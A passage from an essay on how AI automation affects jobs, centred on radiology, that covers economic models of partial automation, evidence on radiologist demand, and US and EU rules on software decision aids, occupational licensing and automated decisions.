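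The work needed to fix the remaining errors depends heavily on whether anyone can tell where they are. Suppose that software misreads 20 of 1,000 X-rays. If it marks 100 as doubtful and those include all 20 errors, a radiologist has to read only 100. If the errors look like all the other results, somebody has to read all 1,000 to find them, so the last 2% takes as much labour as the whole job did before. When the models in the study failed a question, Anthropic's expressed doubt or offered alternatives 39% of the time, Google's 14% and OpenAI's 7%. Kelly and colleagues did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so even these warnings may not help anyone find the errors.

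Good average accuracy is enough when errors are minor, easy to reverse, or likely to cancel out. A zoologist using software to count animals in thousands of photographs can tolerate some mistakes, as long as the software doesn't keep confusing the same two species. Good average accuracy is also enough for speech recognition in radiology reports, because the radiologist reads the text before signing it. The software must be reliable in every case if a single error could do serious harm and nobody would catch it in time, as when it calculates a drug dose or clears an X-ray that no radiologist will see.

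Li and colleagues leave the harm from errors out of their model, although the results on sorting X-rays show that it strongly affects which cases need a person. In their model, when each industry shares its software, 24% of airport security screeners' working time is automated, almost all of it fully, because the choices are simple. Only about 6% of zoologists' time is automated, because there are so many species to tell apart. But missing a bomb is far worse than misidentifying a bird. Sharing one system makes full automation affordable, but it also means that every airport would miss the same kind of bag, whereas human screeners make different mistakes. Buying from several suppliers might not help much, since models from different companies often failed the same variants in Kelly and colleagues' test.

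## What happens to a job when some of its tasks are automated

Most jobs consist of several tasks, so when software takes over one of them, the worker has more time for the others. That can make the worker more valuable to an employer. In Li and colleagues' model, by contrast, the software only saves the hours people spent on the task it takes over.

### More time for what remains

Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (January 2026) builds this effect into a model of jobs in which one bad step spoils the result. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a worker has a fixed amount of time, and the quality of each task depends on the time spent on it. When a machine takes over a task, it does it at a fixed quality, and the worker spreads the freed time over the remaining tasks.

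In an invented example, a job has three tasks, and the value of the work is the product of their qualities. The quality of a task is the share of the day a person spends on it, or m if software does it. Someone who does all three tasks gives each a third of the day, so the value is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/27.

| Tasks automated | Value of the work | If m = 0.2 | If m = 0.5 | If m = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
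| None | 1/27 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| One | m × 1/2 × 1/2 | 0.050 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| Two | m × m × 1 | 0.040 | 0.250 | 0.810 |
| Three | m × m × m | 0.008 | 0.125 | 0.729 |

Automating the first task is worthwhile when m/4 exceeds 1/27, or when m exceeds 4/27 (about 0.15). The person did that task at a quality of 1/3. Software less than half as good can still be worth using because the person's quality on the other two tasks rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Automating the second task is worthwhile when m² exceeds m/4, or when m exceeds 1/4. Automating the third is worthwhile only when m exceeds 1, because a person who spends the whole day on one task does it perfectly.

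Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual indices of "exposure" to AI, which add up the tasks that software could do, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other like this. The invented job would count as two-thirds exposed, but with m at 0.9, automating two tasks makes the work about 22 times as valuable, and the person is still essential.

That conclusion depends on extra time improving the work. If the person's quality were 1/3 no matter how long they spent, all three thresholds would be 1/3, and the whole job would disappear at once. A radiologist might use a free hour to work through a difficult cancer case with the surgeon, but a longer phone call about a normal X-ray wouldn't help.

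### How wages change the thresholds

Suppose that work with a value of 1 earns the firm $2,700 a day, so the unaided person brings in $100, and that the software is free. If the firm employs the person all day even when only one task is left, the wage doesn't affect whether it automates the first or second task. It does affect the third, because automating that task saves the whole wage. Without the wage, the firm would keep the person until m reached 1. At a wage of $80 a day, it drops the person once m reaches 0.97, and at $300, once m reaches 0.84.

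Pay could well rise that much, because when m is two-thirds, the person adds $400 a day to what the software would earn alone, compared with $100 when there was no software. As the software improves further, the person adds less, falling to $219 when m is 0.9 and nothing when it is 1. If pay has risen while the person was adding more, replacing them therefore makes sense sooner. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, likewise warns that once full automation becomes credible, the effect on wages is hard to predict.

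A higher wage can also lower the first threshold if the software costs money and the firm wants to cut costs at the same quality rather than improve quality. Suppose the software costs $20 a day for each task. Automating one task and hiring the person for fewer hours saves money if m exceeds 0.26 at a daily wage of $80, or 0.18 at $200. As wages rise further, the threshold approaches 4/27, or about 0.15.

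Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that the saving on the last task gives a firm much more reason to spend $10 million on automating the only task left in a job than on automating one of twenty. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who score higher on the exposure indices. By the same logic, a job with many tasks could look safe for years and then disappear quickly once other firms' software has automated most of them.

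### Redrawing the job

The invented example assumes that whoever did the three tasks keeps the remaining ones, but a firm may give those to somebody else. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, asks why tasks are grouped into one job. In this model, a job's wage depends on its most expert task, so time spent on any easier task in the same job is expensive. But if the tasks are split between people, the second person has to work out what the first one did and why.

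Suppose a radiologist who costs $280 an hour takes ten minutes to choose the right type of scan for a patient. A technologist who costs $70 an hour could do it for the same money in 40 minutes. If the technologist also needs ten minutes for the choice itself, handing over the task saves money as long as reading up on the patient takes less than half an hour. Software that summarises the patient's record in two minutes could therefore move the task to the technologist without automating any of it.

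According to the model, automation tends to split a job when the machine has a standard interface, so that anyone can pass it work and use the results, and to widen the job when running the machine requires knowledge the jobholder already has. *The Last Ten Per Cent* applies this to a hospital where software has begun to read images. The hospital might create a broad role that combines advising other doctors with supervising the software, or give those tasks to different specialists. A study that compares radiologists before and after the software arrived, as if their job were still the same, would miss much of what had happened to them.

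Redrawing jobs can also hurt less expert workers. The bundling paper finds that protecting the set of tasks in a top job can preserve that job while the less expert role that used to do the automated task disappears. In radiology, senior doctors could keep secure jobs while trainees have fewer routine scans to learn from.

Demirer and colleagues show how software can take over even steps that people do better. When software does several steps in a row, a person has to check only the final output. Giving one of the middle steps back to a person adds another check, and that extra work may outweigh the benefit of fewer mistakes. Consistent with this, their data show that AI was more likely to do a given kind of step in occupations where it also did the neighbouring steps. It did a smaller share of the work where the steps that suited it were scattered. The evidence is indirect, because they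 used a GPT model to work out the order of the steps in each occupation.

Even the task a radiologist does best may be automated if it comes between two that software does well. For instance, if software already measures the tumour and drafts the report, a hospital might also let it compare the scan with last year's, even if radiologists do that slightly better.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

Whether the remaining workers earn more also depends on how many other people could do the remaining tasks. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that automating the easier tasks in an occupation makes it harder to enter, so pay rises and employment falls, while automating the hardest tasks lets more people in, so employment rises and pay falls. The same task can be among the easier ones in one occupation and the harder ones in another, as proofreading is for a professor and an editorial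 assistant.

The main example is American accounting and inventory clerks, whose work was full of routine tasks that computers took over. Accounting software did the filing and arithmetic, leaving accounting clerks to reconcile accounts and solve problems. Inventory systems and handheld scanners did the tracking and price calculations, leaving inventory clerks to count goods and stock shelves.

| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
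|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Adjusted for inflation, pay rose for accounting clerks while their numbers fell, and it fell for inventory clerks while their numbers grew, as the theory predicts. But both changes have other possible explanations. Computers let each accounting clerk handle far more transactions, and firms may not have needed that much more bookkeeping. Autor and Thompson rule this out by assumption in their model but accept that it is a plausible alternative. Online shopping needs a lot of warehouse staff, so its growth must also have created many of the inventory jobs.

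The wider test covers 303 occupations. The two economists measured how expert a task is by the rarity of the words in its official description, reasoning that experts develop their own vocabulary. The results are mostly sensible, with making beds near the bottom. However, singing a cappella scores well above monitoring aircraft from a control tower. They then identified which tasks each occupation lost and gained between 1977 and 2018. Occupations whose tasks became more expert on average tended to have faster wage growth and slower employment growth. Losing tasks, however expert they were, was associated with lower employment.

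The pattern is real but small. In lecture slides also titled *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) report that changes in expertise explain about 4% of the differences in wage growth and 2% of the differences in employment growth between occupations of the same broad type. The framework is therefore more useful for explaining why pay and employment can move in opposite directions than for forecasting what will happen to a particular job.

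Early evidence from generative AI offers some support. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), Klein Teeselink and Carey studied job postings in 39 countries and found that after ChatGPT's launch, wages were slightly higher in jobs where AI could do the lower-skilled tasks.

The forecast for radiologists depends on how much of the image reading software takes over. If it handles only the clearly normal X-rays, the remaining work is harder and specialists become scarcer. If it does all the reading, radiologists no longer need the skill that takes longest to learn, and other doctors might be able to do much of the remaining work. Licensing could still keep those doctors out, which would support radiologists' pay for reasons unrelated to expertise.

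### Hinton's forecast and what happened

Radiology has become the usual test of these ideas because of Geoffrey Hinton's forecast. In 2016 remarks quoted in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, he predicted that software would read images better than radiologists within five years, though "it might be 10 years", and concluded that people should stop training radiologists.

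The first claim has held up fairly well. CheXpert, from 2019, beat most of the radiologists in the experiment that used it, at least by the expert panel's standard. The second claim has not held up. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) reports that Hinton said in 2025 that his forecast had been only about analysing images, and that he now expects radiologists to work with AI.

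The number of American radiologists has grown, but slowly. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* reports that it rose about 12% between 2010 and 2022, to 38,306. The number per 100,000 people rose from 11.1 to 11.5. Training places increased by about a third between 2010 and 2025, so hospitals did not follow Hinton's advice.

Pay and vacancies are better measures of demand than the number of radiologists, which can't respond quickly because training takes many years. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports average pay of $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and 7,469 open positions in May 2026. About a fifth had been open for more than 60 days. Medicus' *navigating the radiologist shortage* cites a recruiters' report in which the median position took 188 days to fill. Medicus supplies temporary doctors, so it benefits from talk of a shortage, but the pay figures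 also suggest one.

The director of the American College of Radiology's research institute said in an interview for Radiology Business' *Neiman Institute highlights key policy issues and solutions in radiology* that imaging volume is growing faster than the number of radiologists. But Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction* reports that the institute expects imaging use to grow by 17% to 27% over 30 years, depending on the type of scan, and the number of radiologists by nearly 26%. That would leave today's shortage roughly unchanged.

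Some of the shortage comes from radiologists leaving. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports that the share who leave each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. Among 38,306 radiologists, that increase means about 540 more departures a year, equal to more than a third of the training places offered in 2025. These extra departures would push up pay and vacancies even if software had no effect and the number of scans had not grown.

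### Why radiologists are still in demand

The popular explanation is that reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that when software speeds up reading and reporting, doctors spend more time on their other work. Dark Daily's *Radiologist Vacancies Remain High, Despite AI Advancements* summarises an analysis in *Works in Progress* which found that radiologists spend only a minority of their time on diagnosis.

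This O-ring argument may turn out to be right, but it can explain much of the past decade only if software has freed a lot of reading time, and there is little sign of that in the United States. Radiologists there still read nearly every image, and those who saw CheXpert's predictions took slightly longer. If reading takes up less than half of their time, there is also less time to free.

Rising demand for scans explains the same facts even without software. The population is getting older, and more Americans have health insurance than in 2010. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, describes a shortage of the technologists who operate the scanners, a job that image-reading software does not do. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 of them, some 600 fewer than is normal for a labour market its size. The shortage fits a general boom in imaging better than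 an explanation based on how radiologists spend their day, though one expensive region is weak evidence.

Regulation could keep radiologists employed even if software did all of their work better. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, argues that such rules make radiology a poor guide to what will happen in occupations without them. This is a strong objection to using radiologists as proof that AI assists people instead of replacing them.

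The software also covers less of radiologists' work than the number of products suggests. Knowable Magazine reports that about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI devices the FDA had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology. But according to Dark Daily, about 60% of the radiology models are for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer, which make up only a small part of the work. A radiologist still has to look at the image, because the software may not cover the condition and its accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points when a hospital's scanners or patients differ from those in the training data.

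The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom Willison quotes, suspects that lists of tasks are the wrong way to think about the question. He could not identify any task at which radiologists beat AI, yet the number of radiologists was growing. He also argues that most people would deny that their own job is just a list of tasks that software could work through. His first point overstates what AI can do, because no software performs a biopsy. His second is more persuasive, because someone has to notice that two scans contradict each other and decide whom to call, and such work may not appear on any list until it goes wrong.

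All of these explanations predict that the number of radiologists will grow, so the growth is not evidence for one over another. The figures also stop in 2022, before most of today's software existed. Better evidence would come from comparing departments that adopt software at different times. If the O-ring account is right, radiologists in the departments that adopt it first should spend less time reading scans and more time on other tasks, and those tasks should improve. If regulation is the main reason, demand for radiologists should weaken first in countries that let software sign reports. If the main reason is that the software is narrow, demand should weaken first for the few kinds of scan it covers fully.

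### When automation would reduce demand

Partial automation helps the people who do the task that limits output. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) shows in a model of the whole economy that automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work on the others, while automating all of them lowers it. In radiology, the limiting step may be reading scans. Chicago Booth Review reports that some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month, which suggests that they are short of people to take and read scans, not of advice about what to do next. If so, software that could read and report most scans alone would take over the task that makes radiologists scarce.

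Hospitals would then need as many radiologists as before only if doctors ordered many more scans. The institute projects that the number of scans will grow by 17% to 27% over 30 years, which would be enough only if reading took no more than about 15% to 21% of radiologists' time. However, cheaper and faster results could push volumes well above that projection.

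## What the law reserves to licensed people

Regulation may be one reason radiologists are still in demand, but it includes rules that work in very different ways. Product rules govern what a company may sell and for what use. Occupational rules govern who may perform a service. Rules on decisions limit how an organisation may make decisions about people, whatever the product or profession.

| Rule | Kind of rule | Effect on full automation |
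|---|---|---|
| US device law | Product | Permits it if the regulator authorises that use |
| EU device law | Product | Permits it if the software passes assessment for that use |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Product | Permits it if people can oversee and stop the system |
| State medical practice acts | Occupational | Forbid unlicensed diagnosis and treatment, but it is unclear how they apply to software |
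| US mammography law | Occupational | Forbids it |
| Illinois law on therapy | Occupational | Forbids it, along with some decision aids |
| California law on health insurers | Occupational | Forbids it for denials of care |
| Bans on unlicensed legal practice | Occupational | Forbid tailored advice, with exemptions for software in some states |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decision | Forbids it for important decisions, with exceptions |

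A company has to satisfy every rule that applies to it. For instance, Oxipit's CE mark does not let a British hospital issue an X-ray report without a human signature.

### When software needs the FDA's permission

In the United States, software intended for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device, and its maker has to follow the FDA's rules. Congress exempted some decision aids in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued in January, explains how it applies the exemption. Software is exempt only if it meets four criteria:

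1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional or gives them recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
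4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads X-rays counts as a medical device because it analyses images, even if a radiologist checks every result. Software that works from written information can be exempt, depending largely on the professional's role. The FDA denies the exemption to software meant to replace or direct a professional's judgement. It also denies it to software for urgent decisions, because a doctor in a hurry has no time to check a recommendation and is more likely to follow a wrong one. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify either.

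The FDA gives dozens of examples, and some very similar products end up on opposite sides of the line.

| Exempt, or the FDA does not enforce the device rules | Device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours from the same facts |
| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis | Does the same, but produces the findings from the image |
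| Recommends a course of care for long-lasting back pain | Recommends a course of care for back pain after an injury |
| Ranks cancer drugs and gives the doctor the full studies behind the ranking | Ranks depression treatments without giving the full studies |

The FDA expects doctors who can see the basis for a recommendation to judge it for themselves. The dermatology experiment with CORA gives some reason to doubt that they will, since doctors who thought a source supported CORA's answer were more likely to accept the answer even when it was wrong.

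The January guidance is more permissive than the FDA's 2022 version, which treated software as a device if it gave a single specific recommendation. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey quotes the researcher Bill Lotter, who thinks this "opens the door" to many uses of language models, such as drafting a radiology report's conclusions from the radiologist's findings. But Lotter expects little effect on software that reads images. The law firm Covington argues in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the change is not fundamental. The FDA could also easily reverse it without Congress, because it has only promised not to enforce the rules.

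These criteria make a decision aid easier to sell than a fully automated system, because software that gives doctors advice based on written records may avoid FDA review. Full automation is still allowed, since software that fails the criteria may reach the market if the FDA authorises it.

### Software authorised only to assist

The FDA authorises a device for a particular use, and that use may require a clinician. The Code of Federal Regulations, for example, describes systems that process medical images "for the purposes of interpretation by a trained practitioner" (*21 C.F.R. § 892.2050*). It has other categories for software that detects abnormalities, helps with diagnosis or alerts radiologists to urgent scans. The category for software that marks suspicious areas on an image states that it is not intended to replace a qualified radiologist's review.

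These descriptions affect later products too. Most companies use a route called 510(k), in which they must show that a new device has the same intended use as one already on the market and is substantially equivalent to it. If the older product helps a radiologist read a scan, a company can't use it as the comparison for a product that reads the scan without a radiologist. The new product would need a different route, such as De Novo, which creates a new category of device.

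Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June 2026, 84 through 510(k) and two through De Novo. Of the 86, 59 were in radiology. An ordinary 510(k) application took a median of 170.5 days, while the two De Novos took 328 and 485 days. Two cases are too few for a firm comparison, but the shorter 510(k) wait gives a company that wants quick authorisation a reason to describe its software as an aid.

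Even the two new categories are for decision aids. One product, neuropacs, analyses brain scans to help tell Parkinson's disease from two similar disorders. Under its authorisation, the result may only supplement a neurologist's assessment and other tests. The other, DeepView, assesses burns. The FDA required evidence of how well it works by itself and evidence that people characterise burns better with it than without help. A maker that wanted to remove the clinician would instead have to show that the software alone is safe enough.

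The FDA's authorisation of software for a particular use restricts the company selling it more than the doctor using it. Federal law generally prevents the FDA from interfering with how a practitioner uses a legally marketed device to treat a patient. A hospital that stopped checking a decision aid's results would probably have more trouble with licensing law, insurers' payment rules and lawsuits than with the FDA.

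### European device rules and the duty of oversight

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation does not require a professional to confirm software's conclusions. The European Commission describes four classes of device, from class I (low risk) through IIa and IIb to class III (high risk). Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess products in class IIa and above before they are sold.

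The maker states the product's intended purpose and has to show that the product is safe and performs as claimed. If the purpose is to report normal X-rays without a radiologist, the evidence has to cover that use. The regulation also covers devices that act without waiting for a person. It puts automated defibrillators in class III, along with closed-loop systems that measure a patient's condition and adjust the treatment themselves.

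The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk AI systems, which include most AI-based medical devices that a notified body must assess. *Article 14* requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and they must be aware that they may rely on it too much. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the oversight measures should be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

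That requirement can be met without a person checking every case. A hospital could let software report some X-rays alone, and a radiologist who monitored its error rate and could switch it off would still be overseeing it. The article's rule on identifying people remotely, for example by their faces, supports this reading. It normally requires at least two competent people to verify each match before anyone acts on it, and the article sets no such rule for medical software.

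The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing whether someone is creditworthy. For AI in products that have their own safety laws, including medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

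The AI Act may never apply to medical devices in its current form. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that these devices remain high-risk under the Act, but that the Commission has proposed regulating them mainly under the medical device rules instead. The European Parliament's health committee voted on that reform on 3 December 2026 and kept most of the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies that earn money from assessing devices, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

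### Work that only licensed people may do

Every American state forbids practising medicine without a licence. California's law makes it a crime for an unlicensed person to diagnose, treat or prescribe for any physical or mental condition. Legislators wrote these laws with people in mind, and it is often unclear how they apply to software. Nobody prosecutes the makers of home pregnancy tests for practising medicine, although the tests diagnose a condition without a doctor. A company whose software interviews patients, diagnoses them and prescribes drugs looks much more like an unlicensed doctor. The difference seems to be between selling a tool and offering a service, but it is hard to say which of these a chatbot is.

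Decision aids rarely have this problem, because a licensed person makes the decision. An issue brief by the American Medical Association describes a 2025 Texas law that lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment if they tell their patients. The practitioners must also stay within the scope of their licence and review the records the AI creates.

Some laws explicitly reserve a particular task for licensed people. The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram in the United States. To qualify, a physician needs a medical licence and specialised training, and must have read at least 240 mammograms in a recent six-month period. To stay qualified, they must read at least 960 every two years. Neither better software nor FDA authorisation can remove the requirement for a physician, because it is in the statute.

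The rule also limits how much an American hospital could gain from the Swedish screening programme's approach, which drops the second radiologist for most women. American screening normally uses only one radiologist, whom the law requires. A hospital could still use software to find more cancers or help the radiologist read faster.

Illinois took a similar approach to therapy in August 2025. Its law forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, and may have it draft treatment plans if they review and approve them. They may not let AI talk to clients therapeutically or make therapeutic decisions. Nor may they use it to detect a client's emotions or mental state, even if they intend to check its conclusions, so the law bans some decision aids as well as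 full automation.

The Illinois law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, so a company can partly avoid the law by not calling its program therapy. Utah also passed a law on mental-health AI in 2025, but it regulates chatbots instead of reserving the work to therapists. Companies must tell users they are talking to AI and follow rules on advertising and personal data.

Other laws require a licensed person only for certain outcomes, such as denials. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from using software to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent licensed professional must make those decisions, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a newer Georgia law that requires a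 licensed provider to review and approve any denial an insurer issues with AI.

Rules like these leave room for software to sort cases. According to Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025), most such laws let insurers use AI to approve requests faster. If software approves 900 of 1,000 requests and passes the other 100 to a doctor, the doctor reviews every denial but only a tenth of the requests. This protects patients from wrongful refusals but not from unnecessary treatment.

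American states forbid non-lawyers from practising law, which usually includes advising someone on how the law applies to their situation. In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped customers prepare wills and other documents, broke the state's ban. The legislature responded within months by exempting software that carries a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court then set the ruling aside. A program with that notice can therefore prepare a customer's will in Texas without a lawyer's approval.

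Another American case suggests that the work reserved to lawyers could shrink as software improves. In 2015 a federal appeals court let a lawyer pursue a claim for overtime pay for sorting documents, which he argued was too mechanical to count as practising law. The court noted that both sides agreed that work a machine could do entirely by itself was not legal practice. The decision did not set a binding precedent, and few courts are likely to rule that every task software can do alone falls outside legal practice. The mammography law, by contrast, reserves the task to physicians however well a machine can do it.

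### Whether software should have a licence

One way around occupational rules is to license the software, or the company that runs it. Congress has considered a narrow version of this for prescriptions. Federal law generally lets a pharmacist supply a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner whom the law licenses to administer it. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let AI count as such a practitioner if the FDA authorised the software and a state passed a law letting it prescribe the drug. The bill has not passed.

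The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wants states to license companies to deliver care through AI. Its model bill, the *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would make these companies a new kind of health care provider. The group presents the bill as an alternative to the restrictions in states such as California and Illinois. It argues that AI could relieve shortages of doctors and lower costs, but that insurers have no way to pay for care that AI delivers unless the company has a licence. Companies then either charge patients directly or sell their software to doctors as a decision aid.

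Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the 25 September 2026 version of a proposal that would let a licensed company use "Fully Autonomous AI" to diagnose, treat and prescribe without a person supervising each case. The company would start with a two-year provisional licence and get a full one if its performance matched that of a reasonably prudent human provider. If the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would get the provisional licence automatically, based on its own sworn statement. Rules that significantly restricted what AI providers may do would need approval from two-thirds of an advisory board appointed by the governor.

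The automatic licence is hard to reconcile with the aim of holding AI to a human standard. A company could treat patients for two years before anyone outside the company had confirmed that its software met that standard. But the deadline is meant to stop a regulator from blocking useful software by never deciding.

The state bill also can't exempt companies from federal law. The Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* (2026) says that companies could offer highly autonomous services without waiting years for federal clearance of their devices. But software that diagnoses patients directly doesn't qualify for the FDA's exemption for decision aids, whatever licence its owner holds. The FDA might choose not to enforce its rules, but that would be its own decision. A state licence wouldn't allow software to replace the physician who reads a mammogram either.

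Idaho and Iowa legislators introduced earlier versions of the bill in 2026, and neither state passed it. Iowa's bill separates autonomous services from "advisory AI", whose suggestions a provider or user is expected to review before deciding what to do. A "user" can be a patient, so the bill would have counted software as advisory even if only the patient reviewed its advice, whereas the FDA's exemption requires review by a health care professional. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model laws for state legislators, lists the *Clinical AI Services Act* as a draft its members proposed.

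The AMA opposes giving software a doctor's licence (*Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*) but does not rule out autonomous software. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AMA's October 2026 framework would let an AI system perform a defined clinical function once evidence had shown that it could. The AMA calls this licensure but specifies that it does not mean a licence to practise medicine. In practice, this would be closer to device authorisation than to the Cicero Institute's proposal. For example, a company might get permission for software that adjusts the dose of one drug, but the software would not become a general provider of medical care.

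AFT's *Healthcare workers warn* reports that nurses and physicians also object to the Cicero bill because they fear it would weaken patient protections and the human relationships that good care depends on. Both sides have money at stake, since licensing protects doctors' and nurses' incomes and the bill would open a market to AI companies. Either side may still be right about how the bill would affect patients, but their assertions alone are weak evidence.

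Another option is to have one federal body do the licensing. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, published a proposal for Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight. The office would certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard and charge developers fees to pay for the work. Developers would not have to seek approval in 50 states, but there would be no chance to compare results under different state rules.

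For now the states are acting separately. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, reports that legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026. By the end of July, governors had signed 33 of them in 22 states. These laws cover many subjects, so the total is a poor measure of how many states restrict full automation. Holland & Knight describes a general trend towards restricting autonomous clinical decisions and requiring doctors to tell patients about AI.

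### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to banks and employers as well as hospitals. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their personal data, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban, so it applies even if nobody objects.

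There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. This review happens after the software has decided, so the decision is still fully automated. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use by clarifying that it can apply even when a person could have made the decision.

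Health data have stricter rules. An organisation generally needs the person's explicit consent, or a law that serves a substantial public interest, to automate a decision using them. A hospital that let software report X-rays on its own might therefore need one or the other, if reporting an X-ray as normal counts as a significant decision. It might, since a patient with a missed tumour could go without treatment.

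The hardest question is what "solely" means when software produces a score and someone acts on it. The Court of Justice considered this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. It told her how its scoring worked in general but refused to disclose which facts it had used and how it had weighted them. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions.

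The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank might be unable to because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

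SCHUFA's credit score would normally count as a decision aid because the bank makes the final decision, but the court looked at how much that decision depended on the score. If the bank relied on it heavily enough, SCHUFA could in effect be deciding who got a loan, even though the bank had the formal authority to lend.

It is much harder to tell whether someone draws strongly on a score than whether they sign a form. Suppose a score recommends refusing 100 loan applicants, and a loan officer refuses 95 of them. If the officer would have refused 90 of those 95 anyway, the score changed five decisions. If the officer would have refused only 20, it changed 75. The officer agrees with the score 95 times in both cases, so a count of agreements can't show how much the score mattered. The bank would need to find out what its officers decide without the score, as Agarwal and colleagues did with radiologists.

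Those radiologists probably did not draw strongly on CheXpert, since they moved only a small part of the way towards its predictions. That small movement would help a hospital argue that its radiologists were making the decisions, but it happened partly because they gave CheXpert's evidence too little weight. A professional who correctly gave great weight to very good software might look less independent than one who ignored it.

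Whether a decision counts as automated can also depend on its outcome. A bank might refuse nearly everyone with a low score but look closely at the income and savings of everyone with a high one. Its refusals would be automated under the SCHUFA judgment, while its approvals might not be. The same could happen in a hospital where doctors always order a CT scan when software flags an X-ray but read the unflagged images carefully.

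A decision can legally count as automated even when a person nominally takes part in it. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. The United Kingdom, which has kept its own version of the GDPR, now defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". This definition means that rubber-stamping is not enough, but courts must still decide how much a person has to do.

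American courts have faced a similar problem with risk scores in criminal sentencing. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on the use of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. Judges may consider a COMPAS score, but they may not use it to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. A judge swayed by the score could usually find such reasons in the file, so the stated reasons don't show how much the score influenced the sentence.

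## Who pays when a decision is wrong

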